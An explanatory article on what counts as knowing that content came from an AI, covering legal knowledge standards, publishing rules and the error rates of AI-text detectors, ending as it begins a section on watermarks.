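# What counts as knowing that content or actions came from an AI

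## The fact to be known and the legal words for knowing it

Some laws, contracts and editorial codes apply only to a person who knows, or ought to know, that a text, picture, recording or action came from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Whether someone meets that condition depends partly on the evidence they had, which is often poor because AI-detection software makes mistakes and much material carries no record of its origin. It also depends on what the rule means by "knows". Lawyers developed most of the legal terms for knowledge before generative AI existed, in cases about drugs, bad cheques and patents, and the terms describe quite different degrees of awareness.

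Suppose an editor at a small magazine receives a 500-word article and a photograph from a freelance writer she has never worked with. She runs the article through a detector, software that judges from the content alone whether an AI made it. The detector flags the article as AI-made. The photograph has no origin record, meaning nothing in the file shows what camera took it or what program produced it. The page goes to the printer that evening.

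At this point the editor knows that a program flagged the article and that the photograph's origin record is missing. She does not know that an AI made either one. The program may be wrong, and many ordinary photographs lose their origin data when someone crops them or sends them through a messaging app. She has grounds for suspicion, stronger for the article than for the photograph, but how reliable they are depends on error rates she has probably never seen.

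What the editor knows can decide whether anyone pays a penalty. Suppose the photograph shows a smiling woman holding the magazine, and the magazine uses it in an advertisement for its own subscriptions. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required a business that creates an advertisement to disclose any "synthetic performer" in it, roughly a computer-made person who isn't recognisable as a real individual. The duty binds only a business with actual knowledge, as the law firm Croke Fairchild stresses in its *Client Alert* (2026). A first violation costs $1,000 and each later one $5,000. So if the editor only suspects that the woman is synthetic, the magazine owes nothing (setting aside how an employee's knowledge becomes the company's). If the law also covered businesses that "should have known", the magazine could owe the penalty because nobody asked the freelancer where the picture came from.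 The law exempts media that carry other people's advertisements, so it would not apply to the magazine if a shoe company had created the advertisement and bought the page.

### Four different facts

"This came from an AI" can mean at least four things, and a person can know one without knowing the others. The writer may have used an AI at some point in the work (AI use). The AI may have produced the substance rather than tidied a person's writing (AI authorship). The AI may have been a particular company's system (system identity). The content may be false or misleading (falsity). *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), written for the trade site Press Gazette, collects cases that show how easily one of these can be true without the others.

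In March 2026 the Australian news site Crikey took down four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and, in some cases, find better phrasings. Crikey's guidelines prohibit AI, so its editor needed to know only that she had used it, not that it had written any of the text.

The Wall Street Journal took the opposite line in August. When readers suspected that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI for an opinion piece he published there, he answered "of course I used AI" but denied that it wrote the whole piece. The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, knew about the AI use but thought it irrelevant, and defended publication by saying that the piece expressed the author's own argument. Druckenmiller did not confirm which tool he had used, so the public could be sure that he used AI without knowing which system. That matters little to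 a reader, but a good deal to anyone who wants to hold the tool's maker accountable or look for a hidden mark that only the maker's software can read.

Whether content is false is a separate question from whether AI was used to make it. The New York Times corrected an article in May after it learned that a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI tool's summary of his views, in words he had never spoken. Readers would have been just as misled if the reporter had made up the quotation without AI. The same month, several British and American newspapers ran a picture from a Thai police station's Facebook page of officers who had supposedly gone undercover in drag. The officers were real, but someone had used AI to add the costumes and a dancer. An editor who believed that AI had only brightened the picture would have known that AI was used, but not that the costumes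 and dancer were fake.

Different rules depend on different facts among the four, and the choice is sometimes careless. New York's advertising statute applies when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, even if every claim in the advertisement is true. A label does not make an invented customer's praise for a product lawful, however, because federal rules forbid the fabricated testimonial itself, as Croke Fairchild points out. In the magazine editor's case, the detector's flag is evidence about AI authorship, and perhaps about AI use, but not about whether the article is true.

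### Text that a person drafted and an AI rephrased

AI use and AI authorship are easy to tell apart except in intermediate cases. Suppose the freelancer wrote all 500 words himself, asked a chatbot for a smoother version and sent the editor the result. He used an AI, but that doesn't settle whether the AI is the author, a question that researchers who build detectors have had to decide.

*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) separates the creator of a text from its editor and sorts texts into four classes: human writing, AI writing, human writing polished by an AI, and AI writing "humanized" to read like a person's. The freelancer's article is polished human writing. The paper acknowledges as a limit that a text may go through a longer chain of edits. If the freelancer drafts an article, the chatbot expands it, he cuts it, and the chatbot smooths what remains, none of the four classes fits.

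*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the quantity of AI editing. It scores the editing as S = QM, where Q, the scope, is the proportion of words affected, and M, the intensity, is the average size of the change among those words. An inserted word has an intensity of 1. A substituted word has a lower intensity the closer its meaning is to that of the word it replaced. Two versions of the freelancer's 500 words can therefore get the same score for very different edits. In one, the chatbot swaps 400 words for near-synonyms at an intensity of 0.2, so S = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the other, it leaves 420 words alone and adds 80 of its own, so S = 0.16 × 1 = 0.16. In the second version, the chatbot may have contributed a whole paragraph of claims that the freelancer never made.

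Even the fuller profile follows wording more closely than substance. Inserting one "not" into the article gives an S of about 0.002, though the article may now assert the opposite. Deletions get no score under the rule Bao and colleagues use to label their training texts, because a deleted word leaves nothing to label. In August 2026, the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to condense a longer draft of his Financial Times column, and the newspaper added a note saying that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. If the tool had only deleted words, every remaining word would have been Hausmann's and the score would have been zero, but he would still have broken the rule.

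There is some evidence that AI-edited text differs from AI-generated text in kind, not just in degree. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited versions of human texts. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, here meaning that its words were spread more evenly. Editing increased variety only slightly and lowered entropy. The experiments covered English and openly downloadable models, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest commercial systems, but it is a reason to treat AI use and AI authorship as separate facts with separate evidence.

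What a flag means therefore depends on how the detector's designers chose to classify AI-polished text. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers, groups such text with human text in its public demonstration and reports only the rest as AI. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Jari, 2025) likewise treats it as an error to attribute a lightly polished human article to AI, and every detector tested on such articles made that error often. The freelancer's rephrased draft might pass one detector and fail another even if both work as designed. The magazine editor needs to know how her detector classifies such drafts before she can tell what its flag is evidence of.

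Rule-makers face the same choice. Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, counts text as "AI-generated" if a tool created it, even after substantial human editing, and requires publishers to report it. "AI-assisted" content needs no report. The EU's labelling rules have a similar exception for standard editing that leaves substance and meaning unchanged, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Neither rule settles the case of Professor Cath Ellis, whose article the Sydney Morning Herald removed in June 2026. Her university said she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot and that the model's summary formed the basis of the early drafts. She insisted that she wrote the piece "with" AI and not "by" it. She would probably pass Gigot's test at the Wall Street Journal, but Amazon would require her to report the text because the tool produced it, even if the ideas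 were hers.

Amazon's line has one practical advantage. A writer can truthfully say which side of it he is on, because it depends on whether an AI wrote the first version of any passage, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "AI-generated."

### From actual knowledge to liability without fault

A rule must also specify how aware of the relevant fact a person must be. The standard American definitions of these levels of awareness come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute that the American Law Institute drafted and many states have borrowed from. Suppose the freelancer's photograph is AI-made, a rule penalises publishing AI-made photographs without a label, and only the mental-state word in the rule changes.

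Actual knowledge means being aware of the fact. Under the Code, a person acts "knowingly" with respect to a circumstance when "he is aware" that it exists. The editor has actual knowledge when she prints the picture if the freelancer has told her that he made it with an image generator and she believes him.

Willful blindness is believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The US Supreme Court ranked it above recklessness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). The editor is willfully blind if she is almost certain that the picture is artificial and tells the freelancer not to send the original file so that she can say she didn't know.

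Under the Code, a person is reckless if they "consciously disregard[] a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the fact is true. The editor is reckless if she sees that the shop signs in the picture are gibberish, thinks an AI may well have made it, and prints it anyway because the page is due.

A negligent person is unaware of the same kind of risk but "should be aware" of it. The editor is negligent if she never looks at the signs that any careful picture editor would have checked.

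Under liability without fault, a person is liable for the act alone, whatever they knew or could have found out. The editor is liable even if she obtained a convincing original file and two experts examined it and judged it genuine.

For both recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do, given the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew. So the probability that the picture is artificial does not settle the matter by itself. A one-in-five chance might be tolerable for a picture of a village flower show but inexcusable for one of a mayor taking an envelope of cash. Civil rules that use the words "should have known" usually don't require the deviation to be gross. The US Supreme Court described this milder standard, called constructive knowledge, in a pension case, *Intel Corporation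 Investment Policy Committee et al. v. Sulyma* (2020). It explained that the law sometimes attributes knowledge to a person who fails to learn what a reasonably diligent person would have learned.

Testing an article with an AI detector can expose an editor to a charge of recklessness, which is more serious than negligence. An editor who never tests the article can be negligent but hardly reckless about a risk that never crossed her mind. If she tests it, reads the flag and prints it anyway, she has at least noticed a risk and must now argue about whether it was substantial. Croke Fairchild sees the same tension in New York's statute, where thorough records of how an advertisement was made can supply the knowledge that triggers the duty. The firm still recommends keeping records, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court and partly because related rules impose obligations that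 do not depend on knowledge.

Under the Code, proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so evidence that the editor knew also proves that she was reckless. An offence that names no mental state requires at least recklessness. When an offence does name one, it applies to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. An offence of "knowingly publishing a deceptive AI-made photograph" would therefore require the editor to know both that an AI made the picture and that it was false. An editor who knew that an AI had made it but sincerely thought it an accurate reconstruction would not be guilty. A mistake of fact is a defence when it rules out the required state of mind. A careless belief that the picture came from a camera therefore defeats a charge of knowing publication, but it does not defeat a charge of negligence if the carelessness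 was gross. The Code limits liability without fault to minor offences, which it calls violations, and to other statutes plainly meant to impose it.

### The parties and the evidence they have

A rule about AI content may apply to any of several parties. The maker, which EU law calls the provider, builds the AI system. The deployer, also an EU term, is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for purely personal purposes. A platform hosts or distributes what others post. A recipient reads or sees the content and becomes a sharer by passing it on. One person can hold more than one of these roles. If the freelancer made the photograph with an image generator for a paid commission, he is a deployer. The editor is a recipient until she publishes and a sharer afterwards. Her magazine is also a deployer if it uses a chatbot to shorten the article.

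Some parties are much more likely to know than others. The deployer knows what he asked the system for. The maker may have logs and may be able to recognise its own system's output, though it doesn't know what most customers do with it. A platform receives the uploaded file among millions of others. The recipient has the file and whatever the sender chooses to tell her.

So far, criminal law has applied more easily to the people closest to an event than to the makers of the technology. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers, gives the example of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company or its engineers but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device. The guide makes a similar argument about generative AI. Makers cannot predict particular outputs, so it is hard to show that they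 knew of a particular harm. When a customer commits the crime, a maker is generally liable for helping only if it intended to further that crime. Knowing that some customers misuse the tool is not enough.

All of them draw on the same kinds of evidence. Detectors use only the content itself, while built-in marks need the maker's cooperation. One such mark is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a generator puts into its output so that a matching tool can recognise it. Another is signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to a file. Marks are the natural evidence of system identity. Human testimony and records, such as the writer's statements, drafts, interview recordings and invoice, or the original image file, are usually the best evidence of who supplied the substance and whether it is true.

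A real case similar to the magazine editor's shows why the last kind matters. In 2025, the technology magazine Wired published a feature by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry inside online games. According to Tobitt, in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, the editors became suspicious when the writer could not supply the details their payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the story through two detectors, and both classed it as probably human. After looking more closely at the story's details and further correspondence, Wired concluded that an AI had fabricated the story and retracted it. If the editor had relied only on the detectors, she would have sincerely but mistakenly believed that a person wrote it.

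Human evidence can also leave it unclear whether something came from an AI. In December 2026, the editors of a small literary magazine wrote in *We Got Hosed* (The Martello Journal, 2026) that an anonymous tip and their own analysis had made them "very confident" that a contributor had submitted AI-generated work. The contributor denied it, and the editors declined to publish the name because they did not consider themselves expert enough to pass judgement. Whether their strong, well-grounded belief counts as knowing depends on which legal word applies.

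Three quantities describe how far a test such as a detector can be trusted. Imagine that 1,000 articles reach the magazine in a year, of which AI wrote 100 and people wrote 900. The base rate is the share of tested items that AI made, here 10 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that the test wrongly marks as AI-made. If the detector flags 9 of the 900 human articles, this rate is 1 per cent. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-made items that the test fails to mark. If the detector misses 20 of the 100 AI articles, this rate is 20 per cent. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, says in a statement that appears in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that an author can lose a contract and a reputation through a false positive, while publishers can lose their readers' trust through a false negative.

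Both error rates are measured on articles whose origin is already known. An editor who wants to infer an article's origin from a flag also needs the base rate, which nobody can give her with much precision. Journalists at Semafor tried to estimate one in the summer of 2026, in an analysis excerpted in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). They ran a detector called Pangram on a month of guest columns from The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and The New York Times, 310 in all. It labelled 10 of them at least 80 per cent AI and another 40 partly AI. The base rate is then about 3 per cent if the fact in question is that AI wrote nearly the whole article, and about 16 per cent if partial AI text counts too. Both figures include the detector's errors.

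## What a detector's verdict shows

The magazine editor's detector gave her only the label "AI". The software had scored the article and compared the score with a cut-off that somebody had chosen. How reliable the label is depends on the scoring, the cut-off, and what share of the articles she receives are AI-made.

### From text to score to verdict

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. The text's perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. If the model typically gives each word a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity is 20. Language models favour likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Burstiness measures how much the predictability varies across the text. According to Epoch AI,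 a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on both measures. A weakness of this approach is that people who write plainly are predictable too.

Other detectors are trained classifiers, which learn the difference between human and AI writing from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built several. They took 3,164 abstracts from the journal PNAS, all older than ChatGPT, paired each with an AI rewrite, and trained a small language model to tell the two groups apart. The trained model gives any new abstract a score, and they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of a separate set of human abstracts scored above it. The commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai are also trained classifiers.

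With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human passages but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on scores that run from 0 to 1. At 0.1, Pangram flagged 0.1 per cent of human passages and missed 1.2 per cent of the passages Claude Opus 4 wrote. At 0.9, it flagged no human passages and missed 2.9 per cent of Claude's.

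A detector's score is not the probability that an AI wrote the text. Jabarian and Imas found that the Originality.ai threshold that best separated human from AI writing was 0.0032 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, so a score of 0.01 would count as AI for a novel and as human for a résumé. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that an instructor could read "98% AI-generated" as the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks AI-made. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used the last kind of figure for books, the percentage of text windows that Pangram labelled as anything other than human.

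### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

In June 2026 Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. The human-written set had 495 passages by 99 well-known authors, five from each, split evenly between blogging, fiction and scientific writing. All were written before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have helped write any of them.

Epoch generated the AI passages with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It showed each model five passages by one of the authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then gave the same model a bare prompt on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 style imitations and 297 passages from bare prompts.

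| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | Style imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 (1%) | 32 (11%) | 24 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (3.8%) | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (18%) | 29 (29%) |

Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages as AI-written. Sixteen of these were fiction, one in ten of the human fiction passages. All three detectors did worst on AI imitations of scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero missed the most from Gemini (16 and 12 of 33), while Originality.ai missed the most from GPT-5.5 (13 of 33). Pangram and GPTZero rarely missed imitated fiction.

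Epoch counted a "Mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. If Epoch had counted those verdicts as catches, Pangram would have missed 6 per cent of the imitations and GPTZero 9 per cent. Epoch did not try paraphrasing tools or hand editing, so the test is little evidence of how well the detectors would catch someone willing to spend an hour disguising AI text.

The two clean records on human text are impressive, but by the usual 95 per cent standard, a run of 495 passages without an error does not rule out a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent, or one human passage in 167. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human passages, its chance of getting through 495 independent ones without a mistake is (1 − p)⁴⁹⁵. At p = 0.6 per cent, that chance is still about 5 per cent.

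Even that bound is optimistic, because the passages share authors. A detector that misclassifies one passage by a novelist will probably misclassify another. In the extreme case, where the detector always gets an author's five passages either all right or all wrong, Epoch ran only 99 independent trials and the bound rises to 3 per cent.

Larger samples put a much lower upper limit on the false-positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno ran the version of Pangram that Epoch had tested on 5,000 human abstracts, and it flagged one. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran its successor, Pangram 4.1, on 9,687 human documents in English and got no false flags. By the same arithmetic, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent. One author works at Pangram Labs, and the team left out documents whose human origin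 it did not trust. That is sensible in a benchmark, but an editor can't do the same with the submissions she receives.

Testing several texts by the same person raises the risk that at least one will be wrongly flagged. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on essays by people who had applied to an American master's programme before ChatGPT, with five essays per applicant. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8 per cent of these applicants and Pangram for 0.3 per cent. Both detectors had lower error rates per essay.

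### Genre, length and a cap on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas cover more everyday writing than Epoch does. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and had four models write counterparts of matching length. With each detector at its best threshold for each genre, Pangram flagged no human novel excerpts or résumés, and 0.5 to 0.75 per cent of shopping and restaurant reviews. GPTZero's highest false-positive rate was 2.4 per cent, on Amazon reviews, and Originality.ai's was 2.2 per cent, on restaurant reviews. These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the thresholds were tuned on the same passages used to test them.

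How the error rates vary with length matters more than the exact rates. Amazon reviews averaged about 80 words and novel excerpts nearly 1,000, and a short text gives a detector less evidence. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5 per cent for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's 3.3 per cent. GPTZero also missed 44 per cent of the very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but there were probably only nine of them, since every miss rate in that category is a multiple of one-ninth. Originality.ai refused some of these texts as too short.

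Jabarian and Imas also put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to look human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most categories, while Pangram never missed more than 5 per cent.

One practical proposal is a "policy cap". An institution first decides what share of human writers it is willing to accuse wrongly, then sets the threshold so that the detector stays under that share on texts of the relevant kind, and then checks how much AI text the detector still catches. With the cap at 0.5 per cent, Pangram missed at most 0.35 per cent of any model's passages, while Originality.ai missed 23 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero missed all the AI passages because its false-positive rate was 0.71 per cent at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. At a cap of 1 per cent, GPTZero missed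 3 per cent or less.

The cap lets the magazine decide how many innocent writers it can accept accusing. The magazine should make that decision because it affects fairness and the magazine's reputation. If it relies on the detector's default setting, the vendor decides instead.

### The probability that a flag is right

To work back from a flag to an article's origin, the editor has to combine the detector's error rates with the base rate. If d is the share of AI articles that the detector catches, f its false-positive rate and b the base rate, the probability that a flagged article is AI-made is

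db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Originality.ai made both kinds of error in the Epoch test. It flagged 3.8 per cent of human passages and missed 18 per cent of the style imitations.

| Base rate | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that an unflagged article is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 380 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 822 | 345 | 70% | 2% |
| 50% | 4,108 | 192 | 96% | 16% |

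The same flag is probably wrong in the first row and almost certainly right in the last. If 3 per cent of pieces were almost wholly AI-written, as Semafor's check of guest columns suggested, the flag would be right 40 per cent of the time.

A flag's reliability also depends on genre. If 10 per cent of texts are AI-written, Originality.ai's error rates for each genre imply that a flag is right only 52 per cent of the time for fiction, against 88 per cent for blog posts. An editor who buys short stories should therefore be much slower to act on a flag than one who buys blog posts.

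With a stricter detector, the share of flags that are correct depends on exactly how low the false-positive rate is. Pangram caught 90 per cent of Epoch's imitations. At that detection rate, if 1 per cent of texts were AI-written, 60 per cent of its flags would be correct with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent, and 97 per cent with a rate of 0.03 per cent. Telling such low rates apart takes many human passages, so it matters whether a test used 495 or 9,687.

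Someone who screens many texts can put an upper limit on the share of flags that are false, even without knowing the base rate. On average, that share cannot exceed the false-positive rate divided by the share of items flagged. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has reported that audits found Pangram's false-positive rate to be below 0.1 per cent, and that Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of the papers accepted at another conference, ICLR 2026. So fewer than one in ten of those flags should be false, if the audited texts were like the papers. An editor can do this calculation with a year of results but not with a single article.

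A second detector can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test of two detectors, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram, on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022. The detectors had 5,278 flagged pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. If two detectors with Originality.ai's rates also made independent errors, then at a base rate of 1 per cent the chance that a flag is right would rise from 18 per cent with one detector to at least 82 per cent when both agree. Independence has to be measured for each pair, though, because two products trained on similar examples may well share their mistakes.

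### What a clean result is worth

The last column of the table looks reassuring until the base rate gets high. When half the articles are AI-made, so is one in six of the unflagged articles. Clean results from two detectors add less evidence than flags from both. In the web study, AI-made text that fooled one of the two detectors was more likely to fool the other. This may partly explain why both of Wired's detectors passed the "Margaux Blanchard" feature.

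The larger problem is that AI models keep changing. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite the same PNAS abstracts and sent 400 rewrites from each to Pangram. The share it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 79.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer, an openly downloadable model from Meta. The same version of Pangram had caught all 297 plain passages in Epoch's test. If half of a journal's abstracts were Muse-Glimmer rewrites, a fully human label would be very weak evidence, lowering the probability that a given abstract was a rewrite only from 50 to 44 per cent.

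A model's newness only partly explains the misses. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors only on a company's earlier models, the detectors caught at least 85 per cent of rewrites by most new releases. But they caught only 27 per cent of rewrites by GPT-5 and 4 per cent by Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. Detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models also caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

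Covering every model at once involves a trade-off between false flags and missed AI text. In one test, 23 specialised detectors were run side by side, and an abstract was flagged if any of them fired. This wrongly flagged 12 per cent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false flags below 1 per cent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, so these figures are already dated, and any accuracy figure should be given with its date and the models it covers.

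### Writers who are easy to mistake for a machine

The best-known criticism of detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. *Who Wrote This?* reports that the detectors labelled 61.3 per cent of the essays AI-made on average, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The likely cause was the TOEFL essays' low perplexity, since writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the word choice, the average share flagged fell to 11.6 per cent, even though AI had now edited the essays.

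All seven detectors misjudged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have all misjudged about three essays at most. In 2023, at least, checking with a second or third detector would have done little to help these writers.

Later tests of commercial tools gave very different results. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants, or for applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. The detection company Turnitin reported a gap only for texts shorter than the 300 words it recommends, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The mechanism also doesn't hold in every language. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those of native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) raises the possibility that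 some of the measured gap reflects subject matter or disciplinary conventions, so it compares original and edited versions of the same text.

So the 61 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for today's leading products. Other groups have had less attention. The evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI is so far anecdotal. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) found considerable false positives on social media across a broad set of detectors, and more flags on liberal political posts than on conservative ones.

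### Text that a person and an AI wrote together

Most of the good results above come from texts that were wholly human or wholly AI. The freelancer's smoothed article belongs to neither group.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests of AI detectors on scientific abstracts that an AI had lightly refined. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the refined abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80 per cent of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. The paper treats these flags as a risk of false accusation, but under a rule that forbids any AI use, they would all be correct and the errors would be the abstracts the detectors missed. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues more generally that a tool tuned to common benchmarks may fail under a university's own policy.

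Detector makers also set limits on what their verdicts cover. According to Desai and colleagues, Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only once editing passes a certain amount. Some benchmarks, by contrast, count a text as AI-written after a chatbot has changed 2 per cent of the words. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations and reference lists out of scope. That would exclude an article that a freelancer writes in Spanish and has a chatbot translate.

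Verdicts on how much of a text is AI-made are weaker than verdicts on the whole text. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan put 81 essays through Turnitin. The software flagged none of the fully human essays but struggled with the partly AI-written ones. It may overstate small amounts of AI use and undercount heavy use, according to *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Isley and colleagues found a similar problem in their pre-ChatGPT essays: GPTZero's per-essay false-positive rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence ones. An editor who gets a "mixed" result should treat it only as a reason to ask the writer how he works.

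### Human readers and general-purpose models

Isley and colleagues tested how well people can recognise AI writing by asking five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". The researchers could not observe who had written the recent essays, so they used GPTZero's verdict as the answer key, and the results measure how far the officers agreed with a detector. The officers' AUC was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen essay that counted as AI had a 70 per cent chance of getting a higher AI rating than a randomly chosen one that counted as human. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Of the essays the officers placed on the AI side of the scale, 68 per cent counted as AI-written.

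The officers gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-made, whether or not their suspicion was sound. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and for whether the detector had flagged the essay.

Practice seems to help people recognise AI writing. Jabarian and Imas cite work by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer showing that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can recognise its prose accurately. So an experienced editor's hunch may be some evidence, but she'd have to test herself on articles of known origin to find out how reliable it is.

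Someone checking a text can also ask a chatbot. People mocked the magazine Granta for doing so in May 2026, after readers accused a prize-winning author of using AI. Desai and colleagues think Granta was only a few months early. They gave general-purpose models a single text and a simple prompt, without web access. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one human document in 9,687. Only the newest models do this well. When asked who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas in a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 91 per cent.

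The source of a text's ideas is relevant to AI authorship. When a person had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas correctly in 98 per cent of cases, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30 per cent.

These models also explain their verdicts with quotations from the text. The explanations can be plausible but wrong, so an editor should check them as she would a stranger's. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a text to be human, its explanations sometimes cited a date in the text from before the era of language models. On texts in which an AI had put human ideas into words, its accuracy about the prose fell from 80 to 35 per cent when it used that argument.

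### Pictures, sound and video

The editor's photograph is a harder case than the article. Published evidence on tools for images, audio and video more often describes how they fail than how often. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, voice detectors can fail when someone adds noise to a cloned voice or shrinks the file, and image detectors have the same weakness. Reading a watermark is a different method, but it can also fail. EBU Spotlight, a verification service for European broadcasters, found that Google's tool for reading its own watermark missed an AI image after someone had photographed it on a screen.

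Messaging apps compress and resize pictures, so a detector's score on clean files straight from a generator is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on the photograph in the editor's inbox. Unless she has error rates for pictures compressed and resized in the same way, a verdict on the photograph deserves much less weight than one on the 500-word article.

### Advertised accuracy and where the old warning holds

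A University of Florida team concluded in 2026 that commercial text detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". The paper's title refers to a false negative, and the warning still holds for that kind of error, because imitation, rewriting tools and new models all let AI text go undetected. The older claim that detectors routinely flag human writing as AI-generated is out of date for the best commercial products, at least on English prose of several hundred words that has not been run through a chatbot.

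Many free detectors still often mistake human writing for AI output. In Jabarian and Imas's test, an open detector built on the RoBERTa model flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of human passages, depending on genre. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one widely available detector flagged 81.4 per cent of human passages in Kazakh and rated human text as more machine-like than machine text.

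Sellers' accuracy claims can also be far too high. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which advertised its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing found it 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company had tuned the model only for academic writing but sold it to people checking marketing copy.

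The Commission approved the final order by a 3–0 vote that August. The order bars Workado from making claims about any AI-detection product, including image and video detectors, unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time of the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence. The order binds only Workado, but other sellers can use it to see what the FTC expects of an accuracy claim.

Even if a detector's claimed accuracy of 98 per cent is correct, interpreting its verdict requires the base rate, which is the share of texts that are AI-made. If a detector correctly classifies 98 per cent of human texts and 98 per cent of AI texts, and one article in a hundred is AI-made, about two out of every three articles it flags are by people.

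## What a watermark or a signed record shows

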